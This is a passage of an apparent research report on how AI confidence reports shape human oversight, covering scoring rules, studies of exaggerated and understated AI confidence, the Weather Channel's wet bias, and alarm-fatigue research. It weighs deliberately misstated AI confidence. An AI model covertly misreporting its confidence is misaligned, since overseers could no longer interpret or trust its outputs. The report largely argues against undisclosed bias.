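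A severe penalty for confident errors does not by itself bias the confidence a model reports. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) compares squared error with log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A wrong answer stated at 99% confidence loses 0.98 under squared error and 4.6 under log loss. Under either rule, a model with a 70% chance of being right minimizes its expected loss by reporting 70%. Log loss penalizes a right answer stated at 1% confidence just as severely, whereas w raises the loss on wrong answers without a matching change for right ones.

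Expecting most overseers to have a lot at stake doesn't justify a bias either. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with an overseer who accepts an answer only if the model's stated confidence reaches her threshold t. The model earns 1 point if she accepts a right answer, loses 1 if she accepts a wrong one, and gets 2t − 1 if she rejects the answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, acceptance earns 2p − 1 on average, which is more than rejection earns only when p is above t. The method then averages this reward over many possible thresholds. If they are spread evenly, the result is a reward for being right minus the squared error of the stated confidence.

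Even if the developer gave high thresholds more weight in that average, the model would still do best by reporting p. Raising its report past a threshold gains points if the threshold is below p and loses points if the threshold is above p, however many overseers use each threshold. Uneven weights only make misreporting lose more points in some ranges than in others. A developer who expects overseers with high thresholds therefore has reason to work hardest on accuracy near the top of the scale, but no reason to make the model report less than p.

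### Penalties that decide whether to answer

A developer can also make wrong answers costly without changing the confidence the model reports. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests state a confidence target t in their instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is

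p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 for 90%.

With a confidence target of 75%, the penalty for a mistake is three times the reward for a right answer. The target affects when a model should answer but doesn't require it to change the confidence it reports, so a model that is 90% likely to be right should answer and can still report 90%. If a developer instead triples the weight on squared error for wrong answers, the same model reports 75%.

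The target also corresponds directly to the checking threshold. An overseer who considers an error ten times as bad as a check can set t at 90%, and another overseer can set it at 99% for the same model. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target because the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users, and a test's designers can't know all of these. If the instructions leave the target out, no single model will be best for everyone, because users differ in how often they want a model to decline. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have likewise announced a penalty for wrong answers.

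Models have been poor at acting on such penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for mistakes rose. This was correct, since a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is true. But the models also failed to decline more often, and they would have scored better by using their stated confidence to decide when to answer. One solution is to have the model state a calibrated confidence and let ordinary software compare it with the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) described the first single model trained to follow whatever target a user states. Earlier attempts had produced models that did not distinguish between targets.

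Training can treat a model's stated confidence differently from its decision to flag uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used squared error to train stated confidence, but an asymmetric reward to train a marker that the model emits when it is uncertain during reasoning. The asymmetric reward substantially increased the share of errors that the model flagged, without harming the quality of its answers. Some other reward designs made the model use the marker too often. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) applies an asymmetry to the answers themselves, penalizing wrong answers more heavily if training has made them more likely than they were under a reference model. This changes which answers the model tends to give, not the confidence it states.

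### Exaggerated confidence that improved people's answers

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested overstated AI confidence on four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions. Participants identified the period of a painting or the city in a photograph, judged whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or judged a person's income from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's mark on the same scale, and could then move their own. They never learned which answers were right. The advice presented as the AI's was based on the average response of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated.

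The researchers first collected about 7,900 judgments from 246 participants and used them to train a model of how people take advice. One part predicts whether a person will change her response at all, which happened about half the time, and the other predicts how far she will move. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would give these simulated people the best final answers, using the form

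displayed log-odds = α × (original log-odds) + β

for the answer the AI favours. Here α stretches the differences between weak and strong advice, and β sets a minimum. With α = 1 and β = 0 the display stays as it was, and with β = 1 the AI never shows less than 73%. The search chose a large β, so even weak advice looked fairly confident. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an account by the university's AI institute, gives the example of raising 70% to 80%. People often ignored advice in the 60% to 70% range and acted on it in the 80% to 90% range.

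The researchers then recruited 50 new Americans for each task and showed each person either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration raised final accuracy on nearly all the tasks, by about 2 to 6 points according to Stanford HAI. In a repeat with 50 British participants per task, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The combined American and British results are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

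The gains were larger on paintings and cities, where the AI had the biggest lead over people working alone.

| Task | People alone | AI | How often the AI is right when the two disagree, if their mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 84% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 74% |
| Census | 70.1% | 78.1% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 57% |

By these figures, anything that makes people switch to the AI's answer more often corrects about five mistakes for every one it causes on paintings, but only four for every three on sarcasm. This helps explain why overstatement reduced the benefit of advice in Li and colleagues' photo experiment, where the AI was only five points more accurate than people alone.

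A further test with 100 people suggests that exaggerating the AI's confidence worked by making people follow the AI more, not by informing them better. On the painting task, one group saw the AI's original confidence and another saw the exaggerated version. Two more groups saw the same confidence on every painting, high for one group and moderate for the other, which gave them no clue about which answers to doubt. Adjusted for differences in people's first responses, the gains in accuracy were 19.0 points with the original confidence, 28.5 with the exaggerated version, 29.1 with the fixed high confidence and 26.5 with the fixed moderate confidence. Each group had only 23 to 28 people, and the unadjusted gains were closer together, from 10.2 to 16.6 points. Even the group that saw exaggerated confidence ended at 82.7%, so its members would have done better by copying the AI, which was right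 90.1% of the time.

Vodrahalli and colleagues present the work as exploratory and write that such methods are "not currently suitable for practical use". They studied no experts, and the AI was generally more accurate than the participants. They assumed that people would not change how they used the AI as they gained experience. In their analysis, the best bias for a person can be upward or downward, depending on how well she judges herself and how much she values the AI. Finding it requires an accurate model of her behaviour. Their experiment gave no extra weight to accepting a wrong answer, but they note that a developer could choose a different loss function for high-risk work, which would change the best confidence level to display.

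### An underconfident display as a teacher

Understatement has also produced a benefit in learning, rather than in decisions made with an AI's help. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 images and learned the true answer after each. They then judged another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each judgment. Finally, they judged 180 images with neither feedback nor AI.

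The AI was right 94% of the time in every group. One group of 100 saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious because the researchers had trained it on human probability judgments. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four-fifths of the images. A third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

| Display | Change in the person's own calibration error, from first phase to last | Change in accuracy |
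|---|---|---|
| Original, underconfident | Fell by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041 | +3.8 points |
| Recalibrated | Almost none | +3.0 points |
| No probabilities | Almost none | +2.6 points |

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between people's stated probabilities and the true frequencies. All three groups started at about 0.065. The differences in accuracy gains could be due to chance.

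The novices were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of the probabilities they gave were at most 10% or at least 90%. The recalibrated AI gave similarly extreme probabilities, but they were justified, so novices who saw it had no example of caution to follow. Novices who saw the cautious AI became more cautious, but not noticeably better than the other groups at telling which cells deserved caution, so they seem to have learned to be more doubtful in general. Underconfident novices might need an AI that overstates its confidence.

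The experiment tested teaching rather than oversight. Participants couldn't revise an answer after seeing the AI's prediction, and the final test had no AI, so the results do not show whether someone deciding with an underconfident AI would accept fewer of its errors or waste more time on checks. Better self-knowledge could help an overseer later, since Ma and colleagues found that calibrating people's self-confidence reduced under-reliance. But the cell experiment measured learning on one task in a single session, so it is unknown whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other work.

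### Fitting confidence to what the overseer knows

People may also misuse calibrated confidence because it leaves out what they themselves know. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue that a sensible person trusts an output more as either the AI's confidence or her own rises. They prove that this rule can fail even when the AI is perfectly calibrated.

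Suppose a clerk glances at 200 invoices and has a good or bad feeling about each amount the AI has filled in. The AI reports 80% confidence in half of the amounts and 90% in the other half, and both figures are correct on average.

| AI's confidence | Amounts that are right, good feeling | Amounts that are right, bad feeling | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49 of 50 (98%) | 31 of 50 (62%) | 80 of 100 |
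| 90% | 46 of 50 (92%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | 90 of 100 |

When she has a good feeling, the amounts marked 80% are right more often than those marked 90%. If an error costs 20 times as much as a check, she should accept an amount unchecked only if it is at least 95% likely to be right. Only the amounts marked 80% that she has a good feeling about meet that threshold, because they are right 98% of the time. Accepting only those costs as much as 170 checks (150 checks and one error), but she would have to trust the AI more at 80% than at 90%, which no sensible person would think to do. If she accepts both groups she has a good feeling about, the cost is 200 checks, the same as checking everything.

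Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence human-aligned if such reversals do not occur. Calibrating the AI separately for each level of the overseer's own confidence can achieve this. In the example, it would report 98%, 62%, 92% and 88% for the four groups. Each figure is accurate, so this adds information rather than a bias. The method requires measuring the overseer's confidence first and having enough past cases at each level to calibrate.

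They looked for reversals in data from Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks, using 15,063 predictions by 471 people. Reversals were rarest on the cities task, the only one where people with advice discriminated better than the AI alone (AUROC 0.847 against 0.844). On the other three, they did worse than the AI. This is weak evidence because there were only four tasks and the lead was only 0.003. The researchers also advise caution because the tasks differ in many other ways.

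Their later experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), had 703 participants guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65, of which they saw 21. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise their guess. In three groups the AI's confidence was the same and perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied which cards people saw, which changed how well people's own confidence aligned with the AI's. When their first guess was poor, participants in the two better-aligned groups ended with the best available guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. Changing the cards may have had other effects too.

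A fourth group gives a cleaner test, because its members saw the same kinds of cards as the worst-aligned group and only the AI's confidence differed. The researchers had recalibrated that confidence using data from 302 other players. Recalibration raised the rate of best guesses by about two percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong when people's first guess had been the best one and weak when it had not. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), which uses data from both studies, notes that noise in people's reports of their own confidence can also affect alignment.

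### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

Millions of Americans have used forecasts with a similar bias. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected about 169,000 forecasts for 42 US locations from The Weather Channel's website over 14 months. When the same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, the figure the channel gave most often, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, but it rained 18.0% of the time. The gap was wider from April to September, when forecasts averaged 26.2% and it rained 17.6% of the time.

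If rain stands for an error, these forecasts resemble an AI that reports 80% confidence when it is right 94.5% of the time. A weight of about 4.3 on wrong answers would produce that report. But The Weather Channel's near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, so no single weight describes the bias. Dividing the odds in every forecast by 4.3 would turn an accurate 50% chance of rain into 19%.

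Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* attributes the bias to incentives. People curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus, Silver writes in a passage quoted in Cook's *Accuracy versus perceived accuracy* (2012). According to The Daily Omnivore's *Wet Bias* (2014), Silver also quotes Rose, a meteorologist at the channel, as saying that the channel would be in trouble if its rain forecasts were unbiased.

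Bickel and Kim, who had worked closely with Rose, suggested a more technical cause. Forecasters changed a description such as "partly cloudy" rather than the percentages themselves, and software then adjusted the percentages as little as possible to match. The software counted anything up to 29% as dry and seemed to treat all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. Both explanations may be partly right, so the case does not clearly prove a deliberate bias.

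The bias Silver describes may also serve the channel more than its viewers. Viewers' anger about missed rain harms the channel, but they might not choose inflated forecasts if they knew about them. A developer whose customers complain about missed errors and rarely about needless checks has a similar incentive to understate an AI's confidence, whether or not this serves the customers.

### Different users, adaptation and honesty

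People who rely on the same confidence figure often face different costs from errors and from checking. Suppose an AI with a weight of three has a 94% chance of being right about an invoice and reports 84%. A clerk who opens the scan whenever confidence is below 90% now opens it needlessly. A colleague with a threshold of 99% would have opened it anyway, and one with a threshold of 80% still pays without looking. If all three thresholds suit their users' costs, the bias harms the first clerk and helps nobody.

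Defenders of the bias could reply that a developer who builds a system for one firm can learn that firm's costs, but the developer could then set the firm's checking threshold and leave the confidence calibrated. The threshold affects only the decision to check, while a biased figure may be reused elsewhere. If each of three systems in a chain treats the confidence it receives as accurate and applies a weight of three, a true 99% ends up as 79%. Stanford HAI reports that Zou and colleagues think uncalibrated confidence may be suitable only when an AI works in a team with people, and that they expect calibrated confidence to remain valuable for systems that act largely on their own.

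Overseers may also learn to correct for the bias, and then it no longer protects them. A weight of three lowers every answer's log-odds by about 1.1, and people in the dot experiment learned to correct for a steady bias of roughly this kind within 50 rounds. If the developer later removes the bias, the change can even harm overseers, because someone used to accepting anything marked 75% will then accept outputs that are wrong a quarter of the time.

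Many overseers get too little feedback to adapt to a bias, so it could keep its effect for years. But having little feedback also makes it hard to tell whether the bias helps. The developer would have to choose the size of the bias without knowing how much overseers already discount the AI's reports, and would see few of the consequences.

One objection is that the bias is dishonest, because an AI that reports 75% when its best estimate is 90% misstates its confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their modified AI can mislead the user. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* argues that its results do not "license covertly misreporting model uncertainty". It says the calibrated probability should stay available, and any altered version should be explicit and made for a stated purpose. A confidence of 75% is a claim about how often the AI is right. This makes the bias hard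 to defend by comparing it to the safety margin in a bridge's posted weight limit, which is a rule about what may cross.

Disclosing the bias would meet the objection, but it would also remove much of the reason for having one. An overseer who knows the weight and corrects for it recovers calibrated confidence. One who is told only the direction may do worse, since Li and colleagues' participants still rejected many correct answers after learning that the AI understated its confidence. If the bias is undisclosed, auditors who find that answers marked 75% are right 90% of the time can't tell whether the gap is a deliberate safety margin or poor calibration. An undisclosed bias also fits poorly with the requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly.

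A system can instead state the cost of errors separately. For an invoice, it could display a calibrated 93% and advise opening the scan if a wrong payment would cost more than about 14 times as much as a check. The clerk and her employer could then question and change the assumed costs without having to work out what the 93% means.

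## False alarms and missed alarms, in the laboratory and at work

Many systems raise an alarm when the estimated chance of a fault passes a threshold the designer has set, but never show the overseer the estimate. Researchers have studied alarms in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms for decades, so there is far more evidence on how people treat warnings that are usually wrong than on how they treat an AI that is usually underconfident.

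### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the firm's duplicate checker screens 10,000 invoices, of which 100 are duplicates. The designer can choose among three settings.

| Setting | Duplicates caught | Duplicates missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (flags 98% of duplicates and 20% of sound invoices) | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Middle (flags 90% and 5%) | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
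| Strict (flags 64% and 0.5%) | 64 | 36 | 50 | 56% |

The checker is equally good at telling duplicates from sound invoices in all three rows. A common measure of this ability, d′ (d-prime), converts the two percentages into positions on a bell curve and takes the distance between them. It is zero for guessing and about 2.9 in each row. Only the threshold differs, and moving it reduces one type of error, false alarms or misses, but increases the other.

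Most alarms at the middle setting are false because sound invoices outnumber duplicates 99 to one. The 5% of sound invoices flagged in error far outnumber the 90% of duplicates flagged correctly. If 2,000 of the invoices were duplicates, the same setting would produce 1,800 true alarms and 400 false ones. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, point out that designers typically choose a low threshold because they assume misses do more harm than false alarms, and that the false-alarm rate rises further when hazards are rare.

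That choice can be right even if 85% of alarms are false. If a missed duplicate costs 100 times as much as a check and the clerk answers every alarm, the middle setting costs as much as 1,585 checks and the strict one as much as 3,714. But if the false alarms at the middle setting lead her to ignore more than about a quarter of all alarms, the strict setting costs less. The best threshold therefore depends on how people respond to false alarms.

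### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer of Ben-Gurion University distinguished two responses to an alarm system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing while it is silent. (This meaning of reliance is narrower than the one in "over-reliance", which includes following a false alarm.) Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance should depend only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often silence means all is well. At the middle setting, the clerk has some reason to doubt an alarm but little reason to open the 9,415 invoices that raised none, because only ten of them are duplicates.

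Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance with an alarm is independent of their reliance on it. In the study, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group of eight had no aid. Each of the other three groups heard a different voice alarm, of which one was perfect, one gave 32 false alarms and one missed 32 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right.

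| | No aid | Perfect aid | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in detecting failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time on trials with a true alarm | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

The two faulty aids were wrong equally often. One sounded an alarm on 72 trials and was right on 40 of them, but whenever it was silent, the gauge was safe. The other was silent on 72 trials and right on 40 of them, but its alarms were always true. Students did significantly worse with the aid that gave false alarms than with the one that missed dangers, and worse than with no aid. Judging by how often they agreed with the aids, the average student made about 15 wrong decisions in 80 trials with the first aid, mostly by accepting false alarms, and about nine with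 the second.

Students whose aid missed failures still answered its alarms at once, so the misses had not weakened their compliance. But they no longer relied on its silence as a sign that nothing had failed. They watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed. False alarms weakened compliance and seemed to weaken reliance too. Before any alarm or failure, students whose aid gave false alarms tracked the target worse than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they were already watching the gauge.

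The evidence about reliance is weaker than the evidence about compliance. The false-alarm aid sounded on nine trials out of ten, so students had good reason to look at the gauge before an alarm even if they trusted the aid when it was silent. Dixon and colleagues list this as one possible explanation, and also suggest that frequent alarms are distracting in themselves and that people notice a false alarm more easily than a miss. Average tracking error was 243 with false alarms and 182 with misses, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups were small, and the miss group had only seven members after the researchers dropped one for very poor tracking.

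Wiczorek and colleagues found the same asymmetry with an aid that made both kinds of mistake. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, much as a guard scans luggage. Before each image, they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". When 95% of red cues were right, students relied on the green ones. When only 75% of red cues were right, they did not rely on the green ones, although 90% of those were right in both groups. Making the green cues less accurate had no clear effect on compliance with the red ones. Students saw a cue and got feedback on every trial, so false alarms were no easier to notice than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a threat, so any doubt about the system makes them look for themselves.

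### When false alarms cost less than misses

False alarms and misses harm different tasks. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots who flew a simulated drone, searched for ground targets and watched for system failures. When busy, pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, compared with four seconds for those whose alarm was prone to misses. They detected 42% of failures, against 58% with the miss-prone alarm and 92% with no alarm. During quieter periods, pilots with the miss-prone alarm spent more time looking at the gauges and found fewer ground targets (61% against 75%), though the difference in targets found could be due to chance. Every group detected all the failures in those periods, so false alarms reduced detection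 only when pilots were busy.

Wickens and Colcombe viewed false alarms more favourably. Their student pilots steered while monitoring a display for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses per 80 aircraft, and in the other it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. With the more sensitive alert, pilots complied less but judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. This comparison is between two experiments rather than randomly assigned groups. The share of silences in which the alert missed a conflict fell from 29% to 18%, while the share of alerts that were false rose only from 22% to 28%, compared with 44% for the false-alarm aid in Dixon and colleagues' experiment.

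Averages can also hide large differences between people. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, gave 41 students 100 trials with an aid whose alarms were right 70% of the time. The share of alarms that students followed without checking for themselves rose from 29% in the first quarter of the session to 54% in the last. By then, 16 students followed more than 90% of alarms without checking, and 15 did so for fewer than 10%. A firm that measured only the average would conclude that its overseers checked about half of the alarms, when most of them checked either nearly all or almost none.

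### Wrong advice and missing advice

The order of harm reversed when the aid gave answers instead of alarms. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), participants diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. An aid gave them perfect advice for several trials, then failed without warning, giving one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none. Missing advice slowed participants and made them somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more. The researchers recommend that such aids show lower confidence when conditions are uncertain.

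This result does not contradict the alarm experiments. A wrong diagnosis is like an incorrect amount from the invoice reader, whereas a false alarm is like a needless request to check an invoice. The timing also differed. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment expected mistakes and encountered 32 of them, so their distrust had time to grow. The wrong diagnosis came from an aid that people had no reason to distrust, and it caused harm immediately. That aid withheld its advice only once, so the result does not show how people would treat an aid that did so every few minutes.

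### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's pulse, breathing or oxygen level leaves a set range. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. Among alarms about a patient's condition, only 12.9% in intensive care and 1.0% on an ordinary ward needed action. The researchers then measured how long nurses took to reach or look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was already in the room.

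| Needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response time | Ward, modelled response time | Ward, observed median | Ward, time by which nurses had answered 75% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

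The modelled response times roughly doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care. But the median on the ward was shortest for the patients with the most needless alarms. The increase came from the slowest quarter of responses, which took nearly an hour or longer. Averages can therefore miss the cases where alarm fatigue would be most dangerous.

The study could not establish that needless alarms caused the delays, because it was too small to adjust for nurses' workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse who knows that a restless baby keeps dislodging a sensor may also be right to finish another task first.

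Bonafide and colleagues later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children, and only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. This larger study found no association between response time and the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours. The researchers thought long-term exposure might matter more. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that they also thought nurses used rules of thumb to judge which alarms were life-threatening.

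Staff in Swedish emergency departments seem to distinguish very well between severe and less severe alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three departments over two months. About 85% signalled a technical problem, such as a loose electrode. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms per hour would add less than a second to the time for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds to the time for less severe ones. Each level of severity had a different beep, which gave staff a reason to keep answering the worst alarms. The data do not show how many alarms were false, or whether the person who confirmed an alarm also examined the patient properly.

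Nurses describe a more serious problem. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), a review, cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. These answers do not show how often this happens or whether the alarms mattered.

Hospitals may be able to remove many needless alarms without a better detector. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have spared staff most of them, but it would also have delayed the alarm by 30 seconds for each baby in real trouble.

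### Air traffic conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers also get many needless warnings. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of alerts about converging aircraft and 91% of low-altitude warnings were a nuisance at US centres handling aircraft between airports. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined. The nuisance estimates are based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they cannot show whether controllers ignored alerts that mattered.

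Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for this "cry wolf" effect in air traffic control because some people had partly blamed it for collisions (*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, 2009). Their report on the research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), used radar tracks to judge 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them, and aircraft there came too close to each other no more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

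Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the early responses suggest why any effect might be small. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar all the time, so an alert often concerns a conflict they have already seen, and they can dismiss a false alert at a glance.

Alert systems can be much worse than those in the US. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) found that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months were false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% reported a higher workload and 38% reported being less aware of the traffic situation. The two true alerts were too few to measure whether controllers had become slower to respond to them.

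### Tornado warnings

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the public can seldom check a warning on a screen. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. They estimated that false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally, so forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

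Casualty figures do not show whether people ignored the warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked residents what they had done after recent warnings. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take shelter or other protective action. Yet after the researchers allowed for other factors, a county's actual ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas.

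It is hard to see how a false-alarm ratio could change people's behaviour if they do not notice it. Residents may respond to a vague impression that they cannot put as a frequency, or the ratio may be correlated with something else about these places that affects behaviour. Residents also defined false alarms differently, which makes the result harder to explain. About 41% described a false alarm as a predicted event that did not happen as forecast, but 35% meant a warning given without good reason. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result.

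Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in four surveys with 4,162 respondents in the southeastern US. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves. In about 30% of the data, the county's ratio was 100%. A county with only a few warnings can reach that figure by chance, which would make a real effect harder to detect. The surveys also relied on people's memory of what they had done.

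Forecasters have meanwhile raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that they now issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less notice. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, though by his and Sutter's estimates the gain and the loss would roughly cancel out.

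### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

Laboratory experiments show a clearer effect of false alarms partly because researchers assign people to alarm conditions at random and change nothing else. Workplaces with many false alarms also differ in other ways. These differences can create a false link, as may have happened with the hospital patients, or hide a real one.

People at work also have information besides the alarm. A controller has the radar picture and a nurse knows the patient, while a student in a laboratory experiment may have only a gauge that is hard to read. Schuler and Yang cite earlier experiments in which people who could verify alarms were less prone to the cry-wolf effect. Ease of checking may also explain some of the variation between workplaces. Controllers can glance at a display they are already watching, whereas a ward nurse has to leave one patient to look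 at another.

Failures were unrealistically common in Dixon and colleagues' study, occurring on half the trials, so even the aid prone to false alarms was right more often than not when it sounded. On the children's ward, a nurse might answer 100 alarms to find one that needed action. The experiments lasted a few hours at most, and students who missed a failure lost part of a bonus. Higher stakes at work could keep people answering alarms that a student would ignore, but years of false alarms could lead them to answer fewer. Neither the laboratory nor the workplace studies have separated these two effects.

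### An alarm compared with a confidence report

An AI that flags its doubtful outputs works much like an alarm. A flag on a correct output is a false alarm, and an error without a flag is a miss. Compliance means checking the flagged outputs, and reliance means accepting the rest. In the earlier example of an AI that marks all 1,000 of its outputs as doubtful when 58 are wrong, 94% of the flags are false. That share falls between the 87% of monitor alarms that needed no action in intensive care and the 99% on the ward. If the AI becomes more accurate but no more confident, the share of false flags rises.

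The comparison with alarms is closest for an AI that gives every output the same low confidence. An underconfident AI may still rank its outputs usefully, but a busy person might not use the ranking. Wickens and Colcombe also tested a graded alert, with a middle level for possible conflicts, and found no overall benefit over a simple one. In their first experiment, the graded alert sped up responses when steering was easy and slowed them when steering was hard. However, they cite two earlier experiments in which graded alerts helped.

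Underconfidence may also waste effort that the threshold rule does not predict. If a clerk responds like the students Wiczorek and colleagues studied, a run of needless flags will make her doubt the unflagged invoices too, and she will open scans that the AI correctly reported as safe. She would then be slower to act on the AI's flags and less willing to accept its reports that an invoice is safe.

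Another difference is that a monitor alarm interrupts a nurse who is doing something else, while a confidence figure beside an invoice can wait until the clerk reaches it. The alarm studies may therefore overstate the harm from low confidence figures, though they may fit an AI agent that stops to request approval. They may also understate the burden of each false alarm, since reading a gauge takes seconds and checking a long piece of AI work can take hours.

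The alarm experiments probably understate the harm of overconfidence. The students Dixon and colleagues tested knew that their aid missed failures, had a gauge to watch and learned of every mistake within half a minute, so they caught nearly all the failures it missed. A clerk who uses an overconfident AI to read invoices usually gets no such warning or feedback.

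## Medical triage and diagnosis

Alarm designers usually assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. Trauma medicine goes further and sets a numerical limit for each error. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage gives a patient less urgent care than she needs, and over-triage gives her more. Either can happen when someone misjudges the danger, or judges it correctly but sets the wrong threshold for acting on it.

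### Unequal targets for injured patients

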